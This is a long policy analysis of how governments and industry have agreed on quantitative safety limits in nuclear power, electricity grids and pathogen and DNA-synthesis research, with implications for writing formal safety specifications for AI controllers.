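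The same problem arises across systems. Someone exposed to 100 systems, each with a limit of 1 in a million, could face a total risk of 1 in 10,000, the top of the British tolerable band. Stakeholders therefore have to decide whether the limit applies to each system, each company or each person.

### Seven years of nuclear safety goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. On 16 May, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission consider numerical safety goals. Two inquiries into the accident also urged the Commission to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

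In October 1980 the committee proposed a trial set of goals that limited damage to the reactor, the risk to individuals and the total number of deaths. The goals also included a rule for when further safety was worth its cost. Most limits had two numbers, one that a plant must not exceed and a lower one to aim for. The committee gave large accidents more weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so an accident that killed 100 people counted as about 250 separate deaths.

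Industry groups circulated rival proposals. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that owners' financial interest in protecting their plants was often a stricter constraint than public safety. NRC's history gives Starr's target for individual risk as both 10⁻⁸ a year and 0.1 deaths per million people. These differ by a factor of ten, a slip that is easy to miss in a negotiation over very small numbers.

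The Commission held two workshops in 1981, on 1–3 April in Palo Alto and on 23–24 July in Harpers Ferry, with participants from industry, public interest groups and universities. Proceedings published by NRC list what degree of safety is "mandatory or desirable" among the questions for discussion. Three versions of the policy followed:

| Subject | Draft, February 1982 | Trial version, 1983 | Final version, August 1986 |
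|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths within 1 mile | At most 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Same | Same |
| Cancer deaths | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, within 50 miles | Same | Same percentage, within 10 miles |
| Large core melt | Less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | Dropped |
| Cost of avoiding one person-rem | $1,000, for improvements beyond the limits | $1,000, mainly where a plant misses a limit | Dropped |
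| Large release of radioactivity | No number | No number | Less than 1 in a million per reactor-year, for staff to examine |

The 0.1 per cent figure never changed. Most of the negotiation was about what it applied to, which other limits should accompany it and how regulators would use it. For example, the final version averaged risk over people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50. This made the limit stricter, because radiation doses are highest near the plant and including people farther away lowers the average.

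The 1983 version was issued for a two-year trial, during which the Commission barred its use in licensing. Staff compared the goals with several past decisions and found them broadly consistent, though the result depended on how they treated uncertainty. In March 1986, the advisory committee was still divided over whether the risks of nuclear power should be "comparable to or less than" those of its competitors, or simply less. The commissioners agreed in late June, shortly before their chairman, Nunzio Palladino, retired. His successor, Lando Zech, signed the statement. Three other commissioners concurred, but two of them added views of their own.

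The process took more than seven years from the committee's first letter. The workshops took only five days, or about 2,000 person-hours if 50 people attended for eight hours each day. Drafting, public comment and the trial took up much of the remaining time.

Agreement was probably easier because the goals committed people to little. They did not replace existing regulations, and regulators could not base a licensing decision on them alone. The statement also left some terms to be defined later, and in April 1988 the advisory committee was still commenting on what "large release" should mean. A formal specification needs that definition from the start, so the same group would have had to agree on more before signing.

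### Combining different limits

If three stakeholders propose yearly limits of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the result depends on the rule for combining them. The last two columns show what happens if one of them exaggerates:

| Rule | Original proposals | 10⁻⁴ becomes 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest view | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Median | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
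| Geometric mean | 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the loosest proposal. The stakeholder who wants 10⁻⁴ could get it by asking for 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With the geometric mean, changing any proposal by the same factor has the same proportional effect on the result, but stakeholders can still gain by exaggerating in either direction. Under the strictest-view rule, nobody gains by exaggerating, but one extreme view or misplaced decimal point can determine the limit for everyone.

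Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that median rules limit the influence of outliers and of strategic voting. This protection depends on each person having one preferred limit and liking others less the further they are from it. According to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026), median rules no longer rule out strategic voting when people's preferences don't follow this pattern. For example, a resident might be content with a limit of 10⁻⁶ because it is safe, or 10⁻⁴ because it is cheap, but dislike 10⁻⁵ because it is expensive and still worrying.

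A round of consultation can be short because a median requires only one number from each person. But people first have to agree on what the number measures, and Bachmann and colleagues say that how to choose the measure and the limit together is an open problem. They also want people to decide democratically how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, and this adds a round before anyone has proposed a limit.

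The outcome of bargaining depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. In the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Suppose a company wants a limit of 10⁻⁴ and residents want 10⁻⁶. Each side gets two points for its preferred limit and loses one for every tenfold move away from it. If both sides get zero points when talks fail, the agreed limit is 10⁻⁵. If the residents could instead keep an existing system worth one point to them, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The parties may therefore spend as long arguing about the fallback as about the limit.

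None of these rules guarantees that a minority can block a limit it finds intolerable. ARIA's team on aggregating safety preferences, led by Markus Brill, has studied this problem. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) give three reasons for a group to rule out an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, they start from the idea that a group should have veto power in proportion to its size. For example, a quarter of the voters can block two of ten options if they all reject both and prefer the other eight.

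The researchers tested several rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people judged AI answers to ethical questions and 60 about who should receive a kidney. Accepting every option with majority support let through an option that a minority should have been able to block in 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases. A rule based on average scores did the same in 12 AI cases and 27 kidney cases. The proportional veto always protected minorities, but it accepted options without majority support in 52 of the AI cases and all the kidney cases. When they then gave objectors more blocking power against options with fewer supporters, the rule avoided both failures in every case.

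These results are encouraging, but none of the datasets concerned limits on risk, and the analysis assumes that people vote honestly. The rule also takes more work from each voter than a median does, because voters must rank the options and decide which are acceptable. Researchers can reduce that work. In the kidney survey, for example, 301 people weighted eight features of patients, and the researchers could calculate rankings of 100 patients from those weights.

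Requiring everyone to agree can take far more questions. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026), co-written by Paul Goldberg of Brill's team, examines how many. In its model, a facilitator proposes options and stakeholders can answer only "accept" or "reject". Each stakeholder compares the proposal with a personal minimum, which might be the system already in use. A proposal can also be a mixture, such as sending 90 per cent of requests to a capable AI model and 10 per cent to a safer one. In one example, no single option satisfies all three stakeholders, but a mixture of 25, 60 and 15 per cent does.

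The facilitator saves time by working out a person's exact limits only when that person rejects the current proposal. For 80 stakeholders, ten options and a precision of one hundredth, the paper's formulas give roughly 12,000 questions in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. At a minute each, that is 200 hours. By the same rough estimate, no method can guarantee an answer in fewer than about 130 questions. The procedure can also prove that no mixture would satisfy everyone, and the group would then know to look for new options instead of holding more meetings. It assumes that people judge a mixture by its average result, but a resident who thinks one option is dangerous might refuse any mixture that includes it.

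### What deliberation costs

Unlike all these rules, deliberation lets people change their minds before they vote, but it takes much longer. Climate Assembly UK brought 108 members of the public together for six weekends in 2020, on a budget of about £520,000, or £4,800 per member. At ten hours a weekend, they spent about 6,500 hours, ten times the 650 hours in the earlier cost model for a first version of a specification. France's citizens' convention on climate was broadly similar, with 150 members and seven main sessions, but its budget was several times larger, at about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member.

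Online voting takes much less time. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* describes a project in which the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had about a thousand Americans help write principles for an AI model. The participants cast about 38,000 votes on short statements. At 15 seconds a vote, that is about 160 hours, a fortieth of the time the climate assembly took. But participants had much less opportunity to question experts or hear why others disagreed. A vote on general principles also doesn't produce a probability, though neither climate assembly had to produce one.

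One of the six sociotechnical teams listed by Ammann's programme, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications. The foundation is also exploring whether participants could help build a kind of case law for AI. Judging cases might suit people who have never chosen between risk limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, though somebody would still have to turn their verdicts into a number.

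A panel needs much more time if it also has to divide the limit among hazards. If 108 people spend one eight-hour day agreeing on an overall limit, they use 864 person-hours. If they then spend half a day on the share for each of ten hazards, they use another 4,320. Leaving the shares to engineers would save five sixths of the panel's total time, but the engineers would then decide who bears which risk.

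## What has agreement taken in electricity grids?

Engineers who want to specify an AI controller for an electricity grid can start from limits that human operators already obey. People agreed on most of these limits long ago, often after a large blackout, so a new project doesn't have to negotiate them again. But some of the limits are much better justified than others, and all of them leave open questions that engineers have to answer to write a formal specification.

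### The limits and their origins

| Limit | Typical form | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a component (N-1) | The grid keeps working normally if any one line, transformer or generator fails | Engineering practice, which North American utilities turned into formal criteria after a blackout in 1965 |
| Frequency | 49.5 to 50.5 Hz in Great Britain | Convention, with a physical basis |
| Voltage | 216.2 to 253 V in British homes | European compromise of 1995 |
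| Shortage of supply | One day in ten years in much of North America, three hours a year in Great Britain | Rule of thumb in North America, calculation in Britain |

"N-1" describes a grid that has lost one of its N components in service. On 9 November 1965, a relay in Ontario disconnected a single transmission line. The neighbouring lines overloaded in turn, and about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost power. Utilities then set up regional councils to write common criteria, and in 1968 they founded the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

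The N-1 rule is popular partly because engineers can check it. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single failures to study, but almost 50 million pairs. The rule ignores probability, so a short underground cable counts the same as a long line through a forest. Agreeing on the rule was much easier than agreeing to make it mandatory. Compliance in the United States stayed voluntary until 2007, after another blackout, in 2003, cut off power to about 50 million people.

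Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, they disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. So there are good physical reasons to have a limit, but Britain's band of 1 per cent either side of 50 Hz is a convention.

The voltage limit is more obviously a product of negotiation. Britain used to supply homes at 240 V and much of the continent at 220 V. In 1995 both adopted a nominal voltage of 230 V, with tolerances wide enough that neither had to change much. Agreement was easy to reach because it committed people to little, as with the US nuclear safety goals.

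The "one day in ten years" rule has the weakest justification. American engineers began calculating the probability of shortages in the 1940s and settled on this figure as a rule of thumb, apparently without comparing the cost of extra power stations with the harm from shortages. Planners also disagree about what the rule means. Some read it as one shortage of any length in ten years, others as 24 hours of shortage in ten years. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, the first reading allows 0.3 hours of shortage a year and the second allows 2.4, eight times as many.

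### How Britain arrived at three hours

Britain's limit has a published derivation, in the UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013). Suppose a country adds one kilowatt of generating capacity. In every hour of shortage, that kilowatt supplies one kilowatt-hour that customers would otherwise have lost. More capacity is worth buying until its yearly cost equals the value of the supply it saves, which gives:

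LOLE = CONE / VoLL

LOLE is the loss of load expectation, the average number of hours a year in which planners expect supply to fall short of demand. CONE, the cost of new entry, is the yearly cost of a kilowatt of new capacity. VoLL, the value of lost load, is what a lost kilowatt-hour costs customers. The government's central figures were £47.18 per kilowatt and £16.95 per kilowatt-hour, so the answer was 2.78 hours, close to the three hours it adopted. Other plausible inputs gave anything from 0.9 to 6.4 hours:

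| Value of a lost kilowatt-hour | Low capacity cost (£31.89) | Central (£47.18) | High (£66.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35.49 (small and medium-sized businesses) | 0.90 hours | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| £16.95 (weighted average) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 3.91 |
| £10.29 (households) | 3.10 | 4.59 | 6.43 |

The capacity cost is for a gas turbine that runs only at peak times. The central figure assumes that the turbine lasts 25 years, that investors want a 7.5 per cent return, and that the turbine earns nothing from selling electricity. Any such earnings would lower the cost customers have to cover, which would make the limit stricter.

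The customer value comes from surveys in which the consultancy London Economics asked households and small and medium-sized businesses to choose between hypothetical power cuts that differed in length, season, day and time. It used their choices to estimate how much they would pay to avoid a cut and how much compensation they would want for accepting one. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the compensation figures were higher. London Economics recommended using those figures, arguing that customers already feel entitled to a reliable supply. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement about what customers are owed, and it makes the limit stricter.

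The government then averaged the two groups' answers, weighting each group by its electricity use. The published figures imply a weight of about 26 per cent for businesses. A limit based only on households' answers would have allowed 4.59 hours of expected shortage a year, and one based only on businesses' answers would have allowed 1.33. A shared limit of three hours therefore gives households more reliability than they said was worth paying for, and businesses less. The government left out large industrial users, assuming they could adjust their demand or get paid for doing so.

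Ofgem, the energy regulator, was meanwhile proposing a value of only £6 per kilowatt-hour for setting the price that market participants face during power cuts. In the formula above, £6 would give 7.9 hours. The value chosen can depend heavily on its intended use. In this case, Ofgem chose a lower figure partly because very high prices pose a risk to those participants.

The formula also combines two different definitions of lost load. DESNZ's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) notes that British law counts "loss of load" from the moment the system operator has to start taking emergency measures, such as lowering the voltage. Most customers would hardly notice these measures, but the surveys priced actual disconnections. If emergency measures covered half of the missing energy without harming anyone, the same calculation would allow about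 5.6 hours.

Agreement came faster than it did on the nuclear safety goals. The UK government's *Draft Delivery Plan Consultation* (2013) ran for ten weeks, from 17 July to 25 September, and the three-hour standard became law in 2014. The formula helped by narrowing the argument to two inputs, and one ministry had the authority to choose them. The formula also settled some questions without much debate. For instance, it treats a thousand homes losing power for an hour and one home losing it for a thousand hours as equally bad.

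### A limit that stayed the same while practice changed

The official standard is still three hours, as the law firm CMS confirms in *Capacity Market reset*. The UK government's *Capacity Market Statutory Five-year Review 2019* (2024) covered only past performance, not possible improvements. In July 2026 the energy minister set new targets for buying capacity after taking the standard "into account" (Shanks, *Security of Electricity Supply*, 2026).

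In practice, Britain aims for something stricter. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) tests each possible amount of capacity against a range of scenarios, working out what buying too much or too little would cost in each. It prefers the amount whose highest cost across the scenarios is lowest. In 2025 and 2026 it then added a margin to keep reliability at the level of earlier years. For 2027/28 that margin is 0.4 gigawatts, which would cost about £19 million a year at the 2013 price of new capacity.

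The government's four-member expert panel supported the margin but argued that officials should now revisit the standard, whose two inputs are over ten years old. The panel had already asked for a review in 2025. It also noted that NESO has a reason to be cautious, because it would suffer some of the reputational damage from a blackout but pays none of the cost of excess capacity. The panel found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position.

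A stricter target may be sensible. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics' *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition* warns that three hours may not reflect the risks of a system that depends heavily on weather. But a formal specification that copied "three hours a year" would describe a less reliable grid than the one ministers have been paying for. Maintaining the standard also takes work, even when the number doesn't change. Between 2014 and 2025 the panel made 107 recommendations on how to calculate the capacity Britain needs, about nine a year.

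### One North American standard, from storm to rule

Under NERC's procedure, the people who must follow a standard can vote on it. A drafting team of industry experts writes a text, NERC publishes it for comment, and companies and other interested bodies vote in up to ten groups, such as generators, transmission owners and large customers. The text needs two thirds of a weighted vote, in which a group with a hundred voters counts no more than a group with ten. NERC's Board must then adopt the standard, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve it before it becomes binding in the United States.

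EOP-012, which requires power stations to prepare for extreme cold, went through this procedure three times:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Power stations fail in a winter storm, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lose power |
| November 2021 | FERC and NERC publish a joint inquiry that recommends new standards |
| October 2022 | NERC submits the first version |
| February 2023 | FERC approves it and orders changes |
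| February 2024 | NERC submits the second version |
| June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders more changes |
| April 2025 | NERC submits the third version |
| September 2025 | FERC approves it, with effect from 1 October |

More than four and a half years passed between the storm and the third version. FERC also ordered NERC to report every two years from 2026 to 2034 on whether the standard works.

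The standard defines extreme cold at each site as the temperature below which only 0.2 per cent of winter hours since 2000 have fallen, or about four hours each winter. This definition, which resembles a formal specification, caused little trouble compared with deciding when an owner could leave a power station unprotected because protecting it was impractical or too expensive. FERC objected to the wording of these exemptions in 2023 and 2024 because it wanted objective criteria. Britain's "reasonably practicable" test also doesn't specify when a protection is too impractical or expensive to require.

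The third version also failed to win enough industry votes, and NERC's Board used a special power to complete it. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* lists this project among the difficulties that led NERC to reconsider its whole procedure in 2025. Even changes to the voting procedure once needed a second ballot, where they passed by 183 votes to 7, according to RTO Insider's *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*. If each of those 190 voters spent ten hours reading, consulting colleagues and voting, that ballot alone took 1,900 hours, almost three times what the earlier cost model allowed for the first version of a specification.

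The time FERC takes to act on a standard varies widely. NERC submitted a cybersecurity standard on 20 December 2024, and FERC (2026) published its approval 15 months later. FERC (2026) published an order on a standard for modelling equipment such as solar farms in February, less than four months after submission. Approval often leads to further work. In June 2025, FERC approved a standard on monitoring internal computer networks and ordered revisions to it in the same decision (NERC, *FERC Orders/Rules 2025*, 2025). The revised text was on the agenda for NERC's board about a year later (*Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials*, 2026).

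NERC has tried at least twice to speed up standard development. Under rules that FERC approved in 2023, a drafting team can finish without a final ballot, and a committee can end a project that has no prospect of consensus. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development* (2023) warns that these rules give NERC's leadership significant discretion. In February 2026, NERC's Board accepted a broader reform that includes setting priorities twice a year, according to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. The law still requires public comment and a balance of interests, which limits how much time NERC can save.

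Data centres are now a test of how quickly grid standards can be agreed. In July 2026, FERC (2026) told NERC to submit one or more standards for large computing loads by 31 December. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026) notes that NERC had already proposed this date and that the order made it binding. FERC also wants a plan for additional standards by March 2027, so the December submission will be only a first step.

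### A frequency limit for an AI controller

Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposes that domain experts, with help from AI, turn rules such as "never let voltage drop below X level" into mathematics. Britain's frequency rules are a good test case because they are already numerical. After a serious but foreseeable loss of generation, frequency may fall below 49.5 Hz for no more than 60 seconds. At 48.8 Hz, relays start disconnecting customers automatically. With *f* for frequency and time in seconds, a controller's requirement could be:

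`G (f > 48.8) & G (f < 49.5 → F[0,60] f ≥ 49.5)`

No controller could guarantee this after every failure, so the guarantee needs an assumption, such as that the grid never loses more generation at once than its largest single source provides. Here N-1 serves as E. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a line north of London, and Britain lost about 1,900 megawatts of generation in quick succession, including much of a large wind farm and part of a gas power station. The operator had reserves for a loss of 1,000 megawatts. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off around a million customers. As at Warsaw, a flawless proof would not have helped, because part of E was false.

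It is tempting to write N-1 itself as "whenever a component fails, the grid stays within its limits". On a day without failures, that statement is true even if the controller kept no reserves at all. A verifier would notice the problem if its world model allowed a failure at any moment. A monitor that only compared the formula with the day's records would not. For monitoring, engineers would do better to use a condition that they can check continuously:

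`G (reserve ≥ largest_source)`

The controller can act on this directly, so it belongs in S. But it protects the frequency only if the reserves respond as quickly as their owners promised, which is another assumption for E.

### Questions the limits leave open

Neither formula determines who loses supply first. In 2019 the relays disconnected whole sections of the local network, including Newcastle Airport. An AI controller could be much more selective, so somebody would have to give it an order of priority. If its designers told it to minimise the cost of lost supply using the 2013 surveys, it would cut off homes before small businesses, because the businesses valued each kilowatt-hour more than three times as highly. The government used those figures to decide how much capacity to buy, and never asked the public whether they should determine who gets cut off.

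The frequency formula limits how long a single breach may last, but it allows 59 seconds below 49.5 Hz, one second above, and then another 59 seconds below. Some research on AI controllers uses much looser limits. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), a group of buildings must keep its average grid use below a threshold. The group could exceed the threshold by 20 per cent for half the day if it stayed 20 per cent below it for the other half. A cable might overheat and fail in that time, so limits on averages are better for controlling energy bills than for protecting equipment.

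Three hours a year is also an average. It could mean three hours every year or thirty hours in one bad winter out of ten, and it doesn't distinguish a shortage that affects one town from one that affects half the country. Any proof that a grid meets the limit would depend on a model of demand, and experts still disagree about how to model it. The 2026 panel asked NESO to explain separately how many data centres it expects to be built and how heavily they will run, to state how it treats rare extremes, and to show how much its forecasts of peak demand depend on these choices.

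### What SAGEflex has produced

SAGEflex, one of ARIA's pilot projects, set out to coordinate the batteries, heat pumps and other small devices that could help balance Britain's grid. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* dates the project from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. The devices would use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, grid operators had not adopted this method because it lacked safety guarantees. The team promised to develop rigorous safety specifications, a set of test problems and a software platform.

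The *ARIA SAGEflex* page from PSAL Oxford, the research group that led the project, lists two key outputs: a method for training the controllers of home devices, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to stabilise grid frequency by adjusting their power use. Both are useful for control, but neither is a formal safety specification with a proof that a controller meets it.

The first of these, by Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, shows what is still missing. The researchers simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network, each with its own small neural network controlling a battery, heat pump or generator. The voltage limit was 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value, so the team had a clear number to work with and didn't need to negotiate one. As a formal property, it would be:

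`G (0.95 ≤ v ≤ 1.05)`

where *v* is the voltage at any point in the network. During training, however, the limit was a penalty that grew when the controllers kept breaching it. On one test day, controllers trained without the penalty let the voltage rise to 1.0862. With the penalty, the peak fell to 1.0595, which cut the worst breach by about three quarters but still made the formula false. Operating costs for the day rose by 6 per cent, from $4,452 to $4,724.

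The simulation also ran in 15-minute steps, so it could not show whether a breach lasted seconds or the whole step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, and proposes a separate safety layer that acts while the grid is running. Such a layer could block a command that would push the voltage above 1.05, if its model of the network was accurate. Without one, an operator using the trained controllers would have to tolerate occasional small breaches, and the people connected to that network would need to agree on how large and frequent the breaches could be.

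## What has agreement taken in biology?

Biology has no agreed figure for the acceptable risk of an experiment on a dangerous virus, whereas electricity grids have published frequency limits, even if parts of them are arbitrary. The US government has argued about such experiments since 2014 and has issued three policies on them, none of which puts a number on the risk. Other parts of biology have agreed on specific rules. Companies that make synthetic DNA have a minimum length of sequence to screen, and the committees that oversee clinical trials agree in advance on which results should make them consider stopping.

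### Why a limit on harm is hard to state

A limit on pathogen research could have the same form as the earlier limit on deaths:

`P≤p [F[0,8760] pandemic]`

Here stakeholders would accept a laboratory whose probability of causing a pandemic in a given year is at most *p*, and domain experts would have to work out whether a laboratory meets that limit.

How dangerous an experiment is depends heavily on context. A strain of influenza that spreads widely in one decade may hardly spread in the next, once most people have caught a related strain. An experiment can therefore become more or less dangerous without any change in the work itself.

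The same result can also be both beneficial and harmful. Research on how bacteria resist a drug helps doctors choose treatments, but it could help someone who wants resistant bacteria. Grid operators don't have this problem, because they can learn how to prevent a dangerous voltage without producing one.

Rare outcomes dominate the total harm. If a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, it causes 1,000 deaths a year on average, although in almost every year it causes none. A laboratory's safety record is weak evidence about such a risk. After 1,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such years. People also disagree about whether a laboratory has already started a pandemic,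 and US intelligence agencies are divided over whether covid-19 came from one (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025).

Without a usable record, experts have to multiply estimates for a chain of events, such as an accident, an infected worker and an uncontained outbreak. If they can place each of four probabilities only within a tenfold range, the product can vary by a factor of 10,000. Real disagreements have been larger. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with virulent, transmissible flu viruses had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did such work, accounted for its specific precautions and estimated less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, so almost any *p* stakeholders might choose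 would fall between them.

### Twelve years of policy on pathogen research

On 17 October 2014, the White House paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, later let ten continue. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, began discussing a permanent policy that month and delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months later.

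NIH paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million to assess risks and benefits for the board. The assessment took about a year and ran to more than 1,000 pages. At the $77 an hour implied by the seL4 project, the money would buy about 14,000 hours of work, or 22 times the 650 hours in the earlier cost model. The analysts mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of natural ones, because data on factors such as human error in laboratories were too poor to estimate absolute probabilities reliably. Such a comparison can show which experiments deserve the most attention, but not whether any of them meets a given *p*.

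The board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and it described that part in words. The policies that followed did the same:

| Year | Research that the policy singled out |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| 2017 | Work expected to create a pathogen that is likely to be highly transmissible, hard to control and highly virulent |
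| 2024 | Work on a wider range of pathogens, including enhanced ones likely to spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease |
| 2026 | Work with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes that could have significant negative consequences for society |

The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after more than three years. Under the new framework, a panel at the health department was meant to review the riskiest proposals. The magazine Reason (2025), which is critical of the policy, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. That might mean that few dangerous experiments existed, or that the policy's wording caught too few of them. There was no agreed level of risk, so nobody could compare the decisions with one to find out which.

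The covid-19 pandemic reopened the argument. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy of May 2024 covered more experiments than before but fewer than a proposal from the previous year. Lipsitch, who had long criticised the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and called it clearer and more specific (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Research institutions had a year to prepare for it. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it, so much of that preparation was presumably wasted. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff understood the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

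The order asked for a replacement within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments with a "substantial risk" of outcomes such as making a biological agent more transmissible, if those outcomes could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Experiments that merely have the potential for such an outcome can go ahead if an independent body finds that the ban does not cover them. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

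None of these phrases comes with a percentage. A reviewer who takes "substantial" to mean 1 per cent would ban an experiment with a 3 per cent chance of the outcome, while one who takes it to mean 10 per cent might allow it. The consequences for society are just as loosely defined. One of the policy's examples is a surge in hospital admissions that "impairs the function of the health system". To put that into a formula, people would first have to agree on how many admissions, over what area and for how long.

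Officials and scientists disagree about whether this wording is an improvement. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the policy "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries some weight because he wants stricter controls. The American Society for Microbiology, by contrast, warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad definitions will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

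The policy also gives two deadlines for guidance on how to apply it, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still had NIH's guidance on its watchlist, and the projects that NIH had flagged were still on hold. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying research on it can also do harm.

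### Who pays for vague wording

Officials avoided an argument over *p* by leaving the limit in words, but researchers now have to interpret those words for every proposal. Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist on any life-science project must decide whether it meets the definitions and confirm the decision in writing. If scientists submit 50,000 proposals a year and spend half an hour on each decision, this takes 25,000 hours a year, nearly 40 times the 650 hours in the cost model. Both inputs are guesses, but the work recurs every year.

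An institution that proposes a borderline project needs a review group of at least five experts, who must help write a full assessment of its risks and benefits. The independent body then has up to 90 days, where practicable, to review the assessment. Under the policy, anyone who fails to report banned research can also lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists therefore have good reason to avoid research that might count as banned, and an unclear definition will probably lead them to avoid more research that would have been useful.

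### What DNA companies must screen

Dalrymple and colleagues used the screening of DNA orders as an example of a system that developers could prove safe. Governments, companies and standards bodies have been negotiating the rules for such screening for about twenty years. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe the American part of this history as a series of reactive steps:

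| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Researchers show that they can make a virus from synthetic DNA |
| Mid-2000s | Private groups develop screening software for voluntary use |
| 2010 | The US government issues voluntary guidance |
| October 2023 | The health department revises it |
| April 2024 | The White House makes screening a condition of federal research funding |
| May 2025 | The executive order calls for a revised or new framework |
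| November 2026 | The White House issues a new policy with verification and penalties |
| October 2027 | The policy takes full effect |

Unlike the pathogen policies, these rules contain a number that engineers can use. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 framework had suppliers check every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and was to lower this to 50 in October 2026. The new policy also uses 50, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, so the figure stayed the same after a change of government that overturned much else. Agreeing on the number was easier because it meant deciding what to check, not how much harm to accept.

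Companies also had commercial reasons to agree. Those that screen carefully have had to compete with others that save money by not screening carefully, and major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would apply to the whole market. In June 2026, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening. Its signatories included former White House staff and people from biology, technology and national security.

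The main technical dispute is over what counts as a "sequence of concern". A list of regulated organisms gives a fairly definite answer, but it misses hazards outside the list and can include harmless sequences, for which the 2024 framework allowed exemptions. The research consortium EBRC (2025) reports broad industry support for the pass and fail criteria in tests of screening software. EBRC also wanted the definition to shift within 18 months from lists to the hazard of the sequence itself. A hazard-based definition would be closer to what people want but harder to specify, because it requires predicting what a sequence does in a living organism.

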